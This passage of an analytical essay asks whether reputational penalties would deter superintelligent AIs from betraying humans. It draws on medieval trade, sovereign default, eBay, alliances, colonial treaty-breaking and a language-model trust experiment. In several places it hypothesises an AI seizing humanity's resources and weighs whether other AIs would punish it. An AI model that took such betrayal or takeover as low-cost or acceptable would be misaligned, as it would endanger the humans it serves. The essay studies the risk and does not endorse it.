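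In another case, Ya‘qūb, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yaḥyā, an agent in Tunisia, of failing to hand over the proceeds of a sale. People turned hostile to Yaḥyā, and those who owed him money withheld it. Ya‘qūb, who had appealed to a court several times without result, threatened to make Yaḥyā's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". Edwards and Ogilvie object that the withheld money belonged to the estate of Yaḥyā's father and that the hostility came from a separate legal matter. Greif replies that both documents concern the same dispute and that Yaḥyā was liable for his father's debts.

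The traders' network could evidently hurt a man, but it didn't always. Khallūf, a trader in Palermo, told his partner Yeshū‘ā that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said. Edwards and Ogilvie take this to mean that merchants often ignored bad reports. They add that news travelled slowly, since a letter could take months to cross the Mediterranean. Two brothers in Algeria once wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Greif answers that merchants didn't all have to hear of every offence, as long as they could ask around before hiring someone.

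The news was also often disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie quote several traders who complained of lies about them. They point out that if a boycott lasted until the accused paid compensation, a merchant could profit from a false accusation. Accusers had reputations too, which gave some protection against this. The leader of the Jewish community in North Africa consoled Yaḥyā by telling him that people remembered Ya‘qūb behaving this way before.

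The other main disagreement is about the law. Edwards and Ogilvie show that traders drew up partnerships in court, certified accounts there and sued each other over debts, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. Greif accepts that the traders used courts, but doubts that courts could control a distant agent. He counts only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in all the secondary works his critics cite.

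Greif's more persuasive evidence is a comparison with Genoa, where he thinks merchants relied on courts and on punishment by the victim alone. About 15% of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns how other traders behaved. In a Genoese archive of thousands of sixteenth-century letters, another historian found none that revealed the details of a deal to outsiders. Greif's explanation is that a cheated merchant who expects a court to award him damages may prefer that other merchants go on hiring the cheat, so that the cheat can pay. Victims who survive a betrayal may therefore have good reason not to tell others about it.

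The comparison has weaknesses, since the Genoese archive is several centuries younger and the Geniza letters survived by accident. But the two sides agree more than their tone suggests. The 2012 version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* accepts that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts, but denies that it was exclusive or had clear membership. Goldberg (2011), in *Making Reputation Work*, also finds that the business community collectively pressured its members, though not in the way Greif proposed.

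It seems safe to conclude that a Maghribi trader with a bad reputation could lose business with people he had never harmed. The letters don't show how often this happened to traders who had actually cheated, or how many traders stayed honest to avoid it.

### Judges who kept records

A central record can make up for slow and unreliable gossip. In 1990, Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast modelled such a record, with the medieval fairs of Champagne in mind. Merchants from distant towns met at these fairs and might never meet again, so a merchant who was cheated could seldom retaliate.

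In the model, a private judge has no power to force anyone to pay. The system works as follows:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. If one trader cheats, the victim can complain to the judge, but only if he made this enquiry first.
3. The judge may order the cheat to pay damages.
4. If the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records it and tells anyone who asks later.

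Traders have a reason to ask about a partner's record, because otherwise they can't complain if he cheats them. Victims have a reason to complain because they may receive damages, and a cheat has a reason to pay because an unpaid judgment would ruin his future deals. If the fees are low and traders care enough about later fairs, they trade honestly even though no pair expects to meet again.

This is a model of how such judges could have worked, so it isn't independent evidence that cheats at the fairs lost business. But it shows that observers can punish a stranger without an army or constant gossip. Superintelligences could presumably run a much better registry than medieval merchants could.

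A registry would help humans only if the judge accepted their complaints. Like contagion, it would also need a surviving victim to start the process, unless someone else could complain on the victim's behalf.

### Can a defaulter do without credit?

Governments that borrow abroad are closer to an agent nobody can punish, because creditors can usually seize very little from a foreign state that stops paying. One traditional explanation of why states repay anyway is that a default would damage their reputation and lose them access to loans.

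Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that the threat of losing future loans can't by itself support lending to a small country, because the country can use the money it owes to buy, in advance, the same benefits it got from its lenders.

Suppose a country is equally likely to have a good year or a bad one, and the interest rate is 5%. It has an understanding with its lenders that it pays them 12 in a good year and receives 8 in a bad one. It pays 2 a year on average, which is the interest on a debt of 40. The loans help the country by making its income steadier.

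One good year, the country keeps the 12 it owes. It gives 10 to a foreign insurer, which promises to pay out 21 next year if that year is bad, and nothing if it is good. The insurer expects to pay 10.5, which is exactly 10 plus interest, so it accepts. The country then buys the same policy every year:

| | Keeps paying its lenders | Defaults and buys insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Good year** | pays 12 | pays 10 |
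| **Bad year** | receives 8 | receives 21, pays 10, keeps 11 |

The country comes out 2 ahead in every good year and 3 ahead in every bad one. The insurer doesn't care that the country has a bad name, because the country always pays first. Bulow and Rogoff prove that under any loan that rests on reputation alone, there is some point at which the country gains by defaulting. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend.

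Bulow and Rogoff's proof allows for lending if creditors can hurt the country in other ways, such as by seizing its assets abroad or blocking its trade. The country can then borrow up to the value of that harm, but a good reputation for repaying doesn't raise the limit. They also accept that a default might damage other relationships, for example by starting a trade war. Cole and Kehoe's model of bankers and workers builds on this possibility.

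This matters for superintelligences because an AI that had just seized humanity's resources would be a very rich defaulter, and could buy what it wanted by paying first. In the cap game, even if nobody trusts Bill, he can still trade by handing over his cap before Rose hands over hers. His bad reputation excludes him only from deals in which the other side has to take the first risk.

Some important deals are of that kind. An AI can pay in advance for metal, but payment doesn't reassure a neighbour who fears an attack. The AI would also need partners who deliver after it has paid. Bulow and Rogoff assume that courts in the investors' countries make the insurers keep their word. Without courts, other AIs might take the money and deliver nothing, and under the rules that Greif described, cheating a known cheat wouldn't harm their standing. The betrayer would then have to retaliate or live off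 its own stores. Bulow and Rogoff mention that states can do the latter by stockpiling precious metals and foreign currency.

### How long lenders remember

Governments borrow a great deal, so something makes them repay. For a long time, it didn't look like reputation. *Sovereign Defaults* (Cruces and Trebesch, 2013) describes an earlier consensus that defaulters didn't pay much more for new loans and often borrowed again within two years. These seemingly minor effects were considered a puzzle.

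Cruces and Trebesch suspected that earlier researchers had missed the effect because they treated all defaults alike. They estimated the "haircut", the share of their money that creditors lost, in all 180 restructurings of government debt with foreign banks and bondholders from 1970 to 2010. The average haircut was 37%, but half were below 23% or above 53%.

In the 2011 version of the study, Cruces and Trebesch found that countries whose haircuts were 22 percentage points larger paid about 1.5 percentage points more interest in the first year after the restructuring, and still 0.7 points more in the fourth and fifth years. These countries were also about half as likely to return to the international capital markets in any given year.

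Lenders, then, do impose a penalty, but it looks modest next to the gain. Suppose a government that owes 100 imposes a haircut of 59% instead of 37%, and so keeps an extra 22. Paying 1.5 points more interest on the remaining 41 for five years would cost it about 3. The government also loses access to loans, which could matter far more in a crisis, but that loss would have to cost it another 19 to cancel the gain.

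Even these numbers may overstate the effect of distrust. A government that imposes a large haircut is probably in deeper trouble than one that imposes a small one, and lenders may charge it higher interest for that reason. Cruces and Trebesch compare each country with itself at other times, which removes lasting differences between countries but not the effects of a decade of economic trouble.

*The Role of Credit History in Sovereign Bank Lending* (2016) notes that defaulters have essentially never been shut out permanently, and that lenders can punish them by charging more for loans instead of refusing to lend. This is much milder than grim trigger. Bulow and Rogoff mention one likely reason. Each creditor has to guess how long the others will stay away, and one that keeps refusing after the others have returned only loses business.

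The political scientist Michael Tomz gives reputation a larger role in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), which covers three centuries of lending. He argues that investors judge a default by its circumstances. A government that stops paying in a depression loses less trust than one that stops when it could easily pay, and one that keeps paying in hard times gains trust. New borrowers pay higher interest until they build a record of repayment. Defaulters could generally borrow again once they settled with their creditors.

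An AI that robbed humans would look bad by this standard, since it would presumably not be acting out of need. But defaulters got back into the market by offering their creditors a settlement, and observers could likewise ask an AI to compensate any surviving victims.

### What a good name is worth on eBay

Letters and bond prices don't make clear whether people reacted to a reputation or to something else about the person who had it. Online markets allow a cleaner test, because one seller can trade under several names.

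Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new name that buyers didn't know was his. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name. The seller and the type of goods were the same, so the difference must come from the record attached to the name.

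This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that observers act on a reputation, but it also suggests how small the penalty for losing one can be. Suppose the dealer takes $100 from a buyer and sends nothing, and his reputation is then worth no more than a new seller's. He loses 8.1% on everything he sells from then on, so his losses match what he stole after he sells about $1,200 worth of postcards. That would deter a dealer who plans to stay in business, but perhaps not one who could take $10,000 in a week and then retire.

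The experiment compared an established name with a new one, so it measured the value of a good record more than the penalty for a betrayal. Resnick and colleagues describe a second experiment in a 2003 version of the paper. In it, the dealer sold under new names, some with negative ratings and some without. One or two negative ratings had no effect on the price, which surprised the researchers.

Established sellers seem to suffer more. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu followed eBay sellers over time. In the version of their study published in 2010, a typical seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first negative rating and shrinking by 8% after it. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first, but did much less damage.

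The two results may be compatible. Buyers already allow for the risk that a new seller is dishonest, so a complaint about one tells them little. They trust an established seller more, so they can lose more trust in one, and most of that loss comes with the first complaint. Similarly, a superintelligence with a long clean record would have more to lose by a first betrayal than one that other agents had never trusted.

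But the sales figures don't come from an experiment, and other causes could explain part of the decline. Illness, a shortage of stock or plans to close could lead to both a bad rating and lower sales. Further complaints also came faster, which suggests that some sellers stopped making an effort after the first one.

Some sellers may escape the penalty. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2004) reports that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave, and possibly to come back under a new identity. It also reports signs that sellers built up good ratings as buyers before they started to sell. A buyer has fewer chances to cheat than a seller, so these ratings are weak evidence of how someone will behave when the temptation is larger.

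### What superintelligences might lack

Merchants, lenders and online buyers usually had many similar partners to choose from. In the example of the overseas agent, the merchant saves 1.8 a year by hiring someone other than the cheat. If the cheat were the only man in Palermo who could sell the goods, and the trade were worth 10 a year to the merchant, the merchant would pay the extra 1.8 and hire the cheat anyway. A superintelligence with only two or three peers may often have no alternative to dealing with one that has cheated.

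Having few partners would also make it harder for the betrayer to replace those it lost. Bulow and Rogoff's defaulter can ignore its old lenders' anger because many new ones offer the same service. An AI with only two possible partners could not replace them if both refused to deal with it. A small number of superintelligences would be less willing to boycott a betrayer, but a boycott would hurt it more.

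The parties in these cases also mostly agreed on what cheating was. The Maghribi traders argued about whether an agent had pocketed the money, and took it for granted that he shouldn't. Such standards can be peculiar to a group. Edwards and Ogilvie mention a trader who had to deny a rumour that he had done business on other merchants' territory. This was apparently a grave offence at the time, though most people today would call it competition. The traders had learned these rules from courts and custom. Superintelligences with different origins might have no common rules, or might have rules that don't cover humans.

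The law usually offered some protection as well. The Maghribi traders had Jewish and Muslim courts, and Greif himself thinks these helped the reputation system by making offences public and settling simple debts without a boycott. Bulow and Rogoff think defaulters have trouble borrowing mainly because creditors have legal rights. eBay or the police can act against a seller who commits fraud. None of these cases shows how well reputation works when it is the only protection.

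Finally, like the investors who pulled their money out of Peru, the observers resembled the victims. A merchant who heard that an agent had robbed another merchant was thinking of hiring the same sort of agent for the same work. A superintelligence, however, might see little resemblance between itself and humans.

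## The record of states: broken alliances and treaties broken with weaker peoples

Merchants and borrowers could usually turn to a court of some kind. States have no authority above them, so a state that breaks its word faces only the punishment that its victim or other states can impose. Superintelligences would probably be in the same position. States also differ greatly in strength, and some have broken promises to peoples who could no longer resist. These cases are the closest historical match to an AI betraying humans.

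### How often states betray their allies

Alliances make good evidence because the promise is usually in writing and a war tests it. An early count by the political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds and two colleagues found that states honoured 74.5% of the alliance commitments that a war invoked. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 2003 and found a rate of only 50%, with reliability much lower after the Second World War. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) estimate that states kept about two thirds of their commitments over two centuries, and show that the figure depends on what counts as fulfilling a promise.

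Whether a state keeps a promise depends partly on how powerful the other party is. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi, 2009) reports, in its review of earlier research, that major powers tend to break their promises to minor powers, while minor powers tend to keep theirs to major ones. States of equal power mostly keep their promises to each other. Leeds argues that this is because major powers are harder to punish.

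Changes in strength matter too. In alliances between two states from 1816 to 1989, Leeds and Burcu Savun found that the rate at which states opportunistically broke the alliance rose by 152% when one member's military power changed. A young AI that made a promise and later became a superintelligence would undergo a far larger change in power than any in these data.

### Do violators find fewer allies?

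Douglas Gibler found in *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) that leaders who had violated an alliance were less likely to form new ones while in office. In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues used data from 1816 to 2000 and gave older violations less weight. They found that a record of upholding agreements raised a state's chance of joining later alliances. This result was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect could still be small.

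Neither result comes from an experiment. A state whose interests have shifted may break an old alliance and then look for fewer new ones, even if other states still trust it.

Kimball and Alatassi looked at the raw numbers and came away doubtful. They took 60 states with alliances that had ended before 1950, noted which states had been responsible for a violation, and checked whether each formed any alliance after 1949:

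| | Allied again | Did not ally again |
|---|---|---|
| **Had violated an alliance** | 17 | 1 |
| **Had not violated one** | 31 | 11 |

In the table, 94% of the violators found a new ally, against 74% of the others. The difference may reflect strength rather than any benefit from betrayal, because strong states break more promises and are also more attractive as allies, and the table doesn't separate the two effects. It also counts a single alliance at any time in half a century as success, so it doesn't show whether a state had to wait or got worse terms.

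The table doesn't refute Gibler either, because he studied the leaders who broke alliances, and most of them had left office by 1950. Italy abandoned its allies in both world wars but still became a founding member of NATO in 1949, under a different government. A superintelligence might have no successor to give it such a fresh start.

### Why states ally with the unreliable

Observers can keep cooperating with a betrayer while guarding against another betrayal. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare alliances to investments. An investor can hold risky assets more safely by holding many of them, and a state can do the same with risky allies. They found that unreliable states were more likely to be in alliances with many members, where one desertion does less harm. States that signed a two-party alliance with an unreliable partner tended to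 sign additional alliances as insurance.

Suppose an unreliable ally has a 50% chance of turning up. With three such allies that decide independently, the chance that at least one turns up is 87.5%. A state with many potential partners can therefore keep dealing with known betrayers, but a superintelligence with only two or three peers could not spread its risk in this way.

States can also ask for better terms. In *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, Mattes (2012) examined two-party alliances from 1919 to 2001. When a prospective member had a history of violations, partners of similar strength were more likely to add safeguards, such as precise conditions, links to other issues and joint military institutions. Weak states also worried about reliability and had the most reason to fear betrayal, but they lacked the bargaining power to get safeguards from strong states.

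A partner's strength can make up for a poor record. FFI, the Norwegian defence research institute, cites a study which found that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since the Second World War. Many states still rely on American protection, though the finding must depend heavily on what the study counted as a commitment.

Like the investors in Tomz's study of debt, states consider the circumstances of a violation. LeVeck and Narang (2017), in *How International Reputation Matters*, argue that a violation is informative only if it separates reliable allies from unreliable ones. If almost every state is deserting, one state's desertion reveals little about its reliability.

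States that break commitments can face penalties other than exclusion from treaties. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that since the Second World War, states have bound themselves to international security institutions to signal restraint, and that breaking these commitments signals a threat. Violators have faced hostile alliances and rivals that armed against them. A superintelligence's peers might respond to its seizure of the Earth in the same way, even if they were still willing to trade with it. But they would have to see its treatment of humans as evidence of how much restraint it would show toward them.

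### Mercer's objection

The best-known sceptic is the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, who wrote *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He was mainly concerned with resolve, a state's willingness to fight when challenged, rather than honesty. He argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character, and conduct they like to its circumstances. If a rival stands firm, a government concludes that the rival is resolute, but if the rival backs down, as the government wanted, it concludes that the rival had no choice. The same conduct may therefore give a state different reputations with different observers.

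Mercer's argument implies that observers who lose by a betrayal will call the betrayer treacherous, while those who gain will say the situation was exceptional. An AI that robbed humans and shared the proceeds might then keep its good reputation among the recipients. But the argument relies on a human bias that a superintelligence updating by Bayes' rule shouldn't have.

Other evidence on resolve is mixed. Kimball and Alatassi mention a study of 54 crises in which a state tried to protect another from attack, where past behaviour had no effect on the outcome. The usual reply is that such studies miss reputation's effect because few states challenge one known to be resolute, and those that do have already taken its reputation into account. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, reject the sceptical view partly on these grounds, and find that past conduct does help to predict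 who will be challenged later. In *When the world's at stake*, a reply to another sceptic in War on the Rocks, they point to alliances as an area where reputation clearly matters.

The statistical studies therefore moderately support the reputation argument for dealings among equals. They cover parties that other states already regard as able to make binding agreements, and for most of the nineteenth century European governments did not regard all peoples that way.

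### The removal of the Cherokees

The Cherokees of the American Southeast had treaties with the United States from 1785. In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not given up. Cherokee soldiers fought alongside Andrew Jackson against a faction of the Creeks in 1814, so when the United States broke its guarantee, it also betrayed a former ally.

According to Assadi, Thomas Jefferson's policy had been to persuade such nations to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could part with the rest. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he describes this as a "semi-coerced sale" that might have left them about a tenth of their land. Many Cherokees did take up this kind of farming, and in 1827 the nation adopted a written constitution modelled on the American one. Removal then proceeded as follows:

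1. Georgia claimed authority over Cherokee territory, where prospectors had found gold.
2. In 1830, Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. It let Jackson, now president, offer eastern nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own.
3. In 1832, the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and Jackson did not enforce it.
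4. In 1835, a small group of Cherokees without authority from their government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the whole eastern homeland for $5 million and land in the west. The Senate ratified it despite the protests of the principal chief, John Ross.
5. In 1838, soldiers rounded up most of those who had stayed. Around 16,000 people had to go west, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died.

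The United States also removed the Choctaws, Creeks, Chickasaws and most of the Seminoles. The policy was public and fiercely contested, and opponents warned that breaking treaties with a weaker neighbour would permanently disgrace the country. There were observers, and they could easily learn what had happened, so the first two conditions of the reputation argument were met.

### Did other powers punish the United States?

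Yudkowsky and Soares cite broken treaties with Native Americans as a case in which the stronger side knew it was playing the last round. Any harm the European powers expected to their reputations did not stop them from breaking the treaties. Yudkowsky and Soares add that these powers "had no spotless reputation to lose", and that their leaders may have felt nothing about betraying foreigners who could no longer threaten them. They acknowledge that European factions mostly kept some of their deals, and that some of the tribes involved still exist.

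Jackson could have underestimated the penalty for removing the Cherokees, so his going ahead doesn't show that there was none. But other powers do not seem to have imposed one. Britain settled disputed borders with the United States by treaty in 1842 and again in 1846, within a decade of the Cherokees' march west, and removal was not an obstacle to either.

European observers were willing to punish Americans when the victims were people like themselves. In 1841 and 1842, eight American states and the territory of Florida defaulted on their debts, much of which Europeans held. When the federal government, which had not defaulted, tried to borrow in Europe in 1842, bankers extended their distrust of the states to it and turned it down. They had not reacted this way when the federal government broke its own treaties with the Cherokees.

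We would expect this if observers distinguish between betraying a weak party and betraying an equal. It is only one comparison, and refusing a loan also protected the bankers' own money, whereas Britain would have gained nothing by refusing a border treaty. But superintelligences would also gain nothing by refusing to deal with one that had betrayed humans, if that betrayal did not make it a worse partner for them.

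### Did likely next victims stop trusting it?

Assadi considers a different group of observers, the other tribes. He argues that removal was a mistake even on self-interested grounds, because it made these tribes distrust American offers and made later wars costlier. In the interview, he makes the stronger claim that tribes further west "would not do business with the United States" and would fight to the death, though he also says he is not an expert on this history.

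This is too strong as a description of what the western tribes did. The United States later signed dozens of treaties with western nations, including those at Fort Laramie in 1851 and 1868, before Congress ended the practice in 1871. Even the five removed nations kept making treaties, and in 1861 all of them signed alliances with the Confederacy, which included Georgia.

Signing a treaty isn't proof of trust, however. A tribe with a much stronger neighbour might sign a treaty that it expected the neighbour to break, because refusing would be worse. Many tribes lacked the option that players have in the optional cap game, where a player that distrusts its partner can decline and keep 2.

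The claim about costlier wars is more plausible but hard to prove. The Second Seminole War, from 1835 to 1842, killed about 1,500 American servicemen and cost at least $30 million, six times what the Treaty of New Echota promised for the Cherokee homeland. But the Seminoles were resisting their own removal, and the war began before the army marched the Cherokees west. The Lakotas fought in 1876 after gold seekers had invaded the Black Hills, which the United States had guaranteed to them in 1868, so they had reason to distrust it without the Cherokees' example. These wars show that victims can inflict heavy losses on a state that betrays them, but they are not clear evidence that betraying one people damaged the state's reputation with others.

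The period before removal offers better evidence that tribes learned from each other's losses. After an 1809 treaty in which several tribes gave up about three million acres, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh built a confederacy of tribes on the principle that none of them could sell land without the others' consent. Its members understood that one tribe's loss endangered the rest, and they acted on that understanding at great risk. They lost because, even together and with British help, they were too weak. The likely next victims of a betrayal have the strongest motive to punish it, but if they are weak, the threat of punishment may not deter the betrayer.

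Assadi's argument also depends on removal having gained the United States little more than Jefferson's policy would have. By 1837, Jackson's removals had opened about 25 million acres to settlers. If Jefferson's policy would have released 90% of that anyway, removal gained only the last 2.5 million. But once the Cherokees had become successful farmers, they held on to their land, and in the 1820s their council refused to sell any more. The alternative to removal was therefore a lasting Cherokee nation on valuable cotton land, so the United States gained much more from betrayal than Assadi suggests.

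Settlers and the state of Georgia got the land from removal, while the federal army fought the wars over it. A single superintelligence would bear all the consequences of its own decision, so it might be more careful.

### The East India Company in Bengal

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is the East India Company, a British trading company with its own army. It offered to make Mir Jafar, the commander of Bengal's army, ruler of the province. He betrayed his master by holding back his troops at the Battle of Plassey in 1757, and took the throne. The Company extracted huge payments from him and replaced him three years later. From 1765 it collected Bengal's taxes itself.

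Neighbouring rulers did react. Mir Qasim, who replaced Mir Jafar as nawab of Bengal, fell out with the East India Company and joined forces with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor. The Company defeated them all at Buxar in 1764. Indian rulers kept signing treaties with it afterwards, often to get its army's help against their rivals.

The Company suffered much more after 1856, when it annexed Awadh, its ally for generations. Many of the Company's soldiers came from Awadh, and the annexation was one of several grievances behind the rebellion of 1857. The British Parliament abolished the Company's rule the next year. Queen Victoria then promised the remaining princes that the Crown would honour their treaties and seek no more territory. Assadi notes that some royal houses, such as Hyderabad's, kept their lands until 1948.

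Of these cases, this is the best example of a great power changing its conduct because it had betrayed weaker parties. The British had just seen how dangerous it was to frighten their allies, and most of the princes were worth keeping because they had stayed loyal or neutral during the rebellion. The pressure came from people inside the Company's territory and army, a century after Plassey, and rival European powers played little part. Humans would be in a similar position only if a superintelligence still depended on them, or on other AIs that identified with humans.

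### Tasmania

Assadi concedes that the colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible case of a total expropriation that benefited the expropriators. British settlers arrived in 1803. Fighting in the following decades killed more than 200 colonists and a far larger number of Aboriginal people. The government moved most of the survivors, roughly 200 people, to Flinders Island. Many died there, and 47 were left in 1847. An Aboriginal community survives today, descended largely from women who had lived with seal hunters on nearby islands.

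Assadi gives two reasons why humans might fare better than the Tasmanians did: the gap in technology in Tasmania was enormous, and the colonists and Tasmanians had never shared a legal system. He also says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with, but this is doubtful. George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, talked many of the survivors into leaving. In 1846, exiles on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, stating that they had made an agreement with the governor and kept their side of it.

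In 1830, the colonial secretary, George Murray, warned the governor that the extinction of the Tasmanians would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government's character. Whatever effect the Tasmanians' fate had on Britain's reputation, the colonists kept the island. The Tasmanians had no powerful trading partners, and no other state had reason to expect the same treatment.

### Observers who resembled the betrayer

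Most of the governments that watched these events had colonies or frontiers of their own. If they had refused to deal with any state that broke its word to a weaker people, they would have had to stop dealing with each other. Superintelligences that had all taken something from humans or another weak party would have the same reason to overlook such a betrayal.

Colonial powers have sometimes objected when another ruler broke promises about the treatment of a weaker people. In 1885, the great powers accepted King Leopold II of Belgium as ruler of the Congo on the understanding that he would allow free trade and protect the inhabitants. His agents instead forced people to collect rubber, with terrible loss of life. After a long public campaign, Britain and the United States, both colonial powers themselves, put pressure on him, and in 1908 he had to hand the Congo over to Belgium. But foreign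 merchants had also complained that he shut them out, and many voters felt sympathy for the victims. The response took more than twenty years, and Leopold kept much of his profit.

In the 1830s, no European government expected the United States to drive its own people off their land. European governments' indifference to the Cherokees' removal is therefore limited evidence about superintelligences, which might overtake one another quickly. Mexico is a closer match for an AI that is strong but could fall behind. It was a recognised state with an army and foreign treaties, yet by 1848, ten years after the Cherokees' march west, it had lost about half its territory to the United States. A government in Mexico's position had good reason to study how its neighbour treated those who could not resist.

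European observers also believed in a racial hierarchy, which made it easy to decide that a broken promise to Cherokees or Tasmanians had no bearing on promises to Europeans. An AI might reach the same conclusion by calculation, or it might see no reason to treat the two kinds of promise differently. The sympathy that eventually moved British and American voters to act over the Congo is also a human trait, which other superintelligences might not share.

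## Controlled experiments with people and with language models

Observers sometimes ignore a betrayal, as European governments did when the United States removed the Cherokees, and history rarely shows why. In an experiment, researchers can vary one possible reason at a time.

### People who hear that someone has cheated others

In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) set up a small market for 144 students. In each of 30 rounds, a buyer with 35 cents could order an item worth 50 cents to him. The seller then either shipped it, which cost him 20 cents, or kept the money and sent nothing.

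In one version of the market, buyers and sellers never met twice and buyers knew nothing about a seller's past. Buyers placed an order 37% of the time. In another version they still never met twice, but buyers saw an accurate record of whether the seller had shipped each past order, and the rate rose to 56%. When the same two people traded with each other throughout, the rate was 83%.

Buyers who could see the records ordered 65% of the time if the seller had shipped his last order, and 33% of the time if he hadn't. Buyers who ordered ended up with an average of 40 cents if the seller had shipped last time, but only 17 cents if he hadn't. A buyer who ordered nothing kept his 35 cents, so buyers were better off on average refusing sellers who hadn't shipped their last order.

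The penalty may still have been too small to deter cheating. A seller gained 20 cents by keeping the money instead of shipping. If buyers looked only at his last action, he then waited about three selling rounds for his next order, while an honest seller waited one and a half. An honest seller made about 10 cents per selling round, so the extra wait lost the cheat around 15 cents, less than he had gained. Buyers also looked at his longer record, which must have raised the loss somewhat.

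Sellers were honest partly for strategic reasons, since trade collapsed in the last two rounds both among regular partners and in the market with records.

Students in another experiment paid much less attention to how people had treated others. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, had 160 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. A computer paired the members at random each period, and there was always a 95% chance of another period. Mutual cooperation gave each player 25 points and mutual defection gave each 10. A player who defected against a cooperator got 30 and left the other with 5. The average rates of cooperation were:

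| What players could see or do | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| **See their partner's move, but no names** | 59.5% |
| **See every move in the group, but no names** | 58.6% |
| **See their partner's move, but no names, and pay to punish** | 74.2% |
| **See every move in the group, with names** | 81.5% |

Seeing every move didn't help unless players also knew who had made it. Even then, Camera and Casari found that the average student tended to ignore how a partner had treated others. Students mostly defected against people who had cheated them personally.

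These results are compatible because the buyers could rely only on other people's experience, while players in a group of four met each other about once every three periods and could soon judge from their own. A few superintelligences on one planet would be more like the group of four. If they behaved like these students, they would judge an AI mainly by how it had treated them and largely ignore what it had done to humans.

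The number of possible partners also matters. Bolton, Loebecke and Ockenfels report in *Does Competition Promote Trust and Trustworthiness in Online Trading?* that competition improved both trust and trustworthiness among strangers who relied on feedback from others. If there were only a handful of superintelligences, they might have little competition of this kind.

### People who pay to punish

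In the version of the group experiment with punishment, a player could give up 5 points to take 10 from the partner who had just moved. A selfish player would never do this, since nobody outside the pair could see it and players could already retaliate at little loss to themselves. But the option raised cooperation from 59.5% to 74.2%.

Those punishers were usually victims, but Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher tested uninvolved observers in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004). They gave one player 100 points to share with another who had none. An observer with 50 points could then take 3 points from the first player for each point the observer spent. Almost two thirds of the observers spent points to punish someone who shared unequally. In a prisoner's dilemma, up to about 60% spent points to punish a player who defected against a cooperator. Victims who had the same option punished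 much more heavily than observers did.

Some people will therefore make a sacrifice to punish a wrong done to someone else, which is the hardest thing observers would have to do for the reputation argument to hold. But the participants were punishing one student's unfairness to another, and they probably acted on a sense of fairness that a superintelligence might not have.

### Paying to check a teammate

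Language models are more like superintelligent agents than students are, although the models learned about fairness and reputation from human writing. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured a model's trust in a teammate by how often the model paid to check the teammate's work.

Four agents have to escape from a room by finding a four-part password. Three of them, A, B and C, run on the language model under test. The fourth, D, follows a script, so the experimenter decides when it makes a mistake. Each game works as follows:

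1. Each agent receives an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other puzzles, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.
2. In each round, an agent can pass, volunteer a complete password, or pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it independently.
3. A correct password frees every surviving agent. A wrong one kills the agent that volunteered it.
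4. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

An agent scores the coins it has left if it escapes and nothing if it dies. Checking an answer uses up coins, but relying on a wrong one can be fatal.

Nobody tells the agents when D has made a mistake. They can infer it if one of them solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer, or if a volunteer dies.

Some models are simply more cautious than others, so the raw number of checks would be a poor measure of trust. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that could reason normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. If a model with memory checks less than the version without memory, it has presumably come to rely on its teammates' records. The average numbers of checks per game were:

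| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when D was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut it by about 40%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

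The last column shows what happened in the ten reliable games after D had been wrong in the first. GPT-5.1 checked almost three times as often as when D had a perfect record, though less than it did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved as if D's ten correct answers had earned no trust. Claude Opus 4.6 was in between. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than when D had never failed, so a single early mistake doesn't always reduce trust by this measure.

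The samples are small. Chen ran each version with failures ten times per model and the version without failures five times. The fall in checking among the four capable models is too large to be chance, but the differences between models are much less certain.

### Who comes under suspicion

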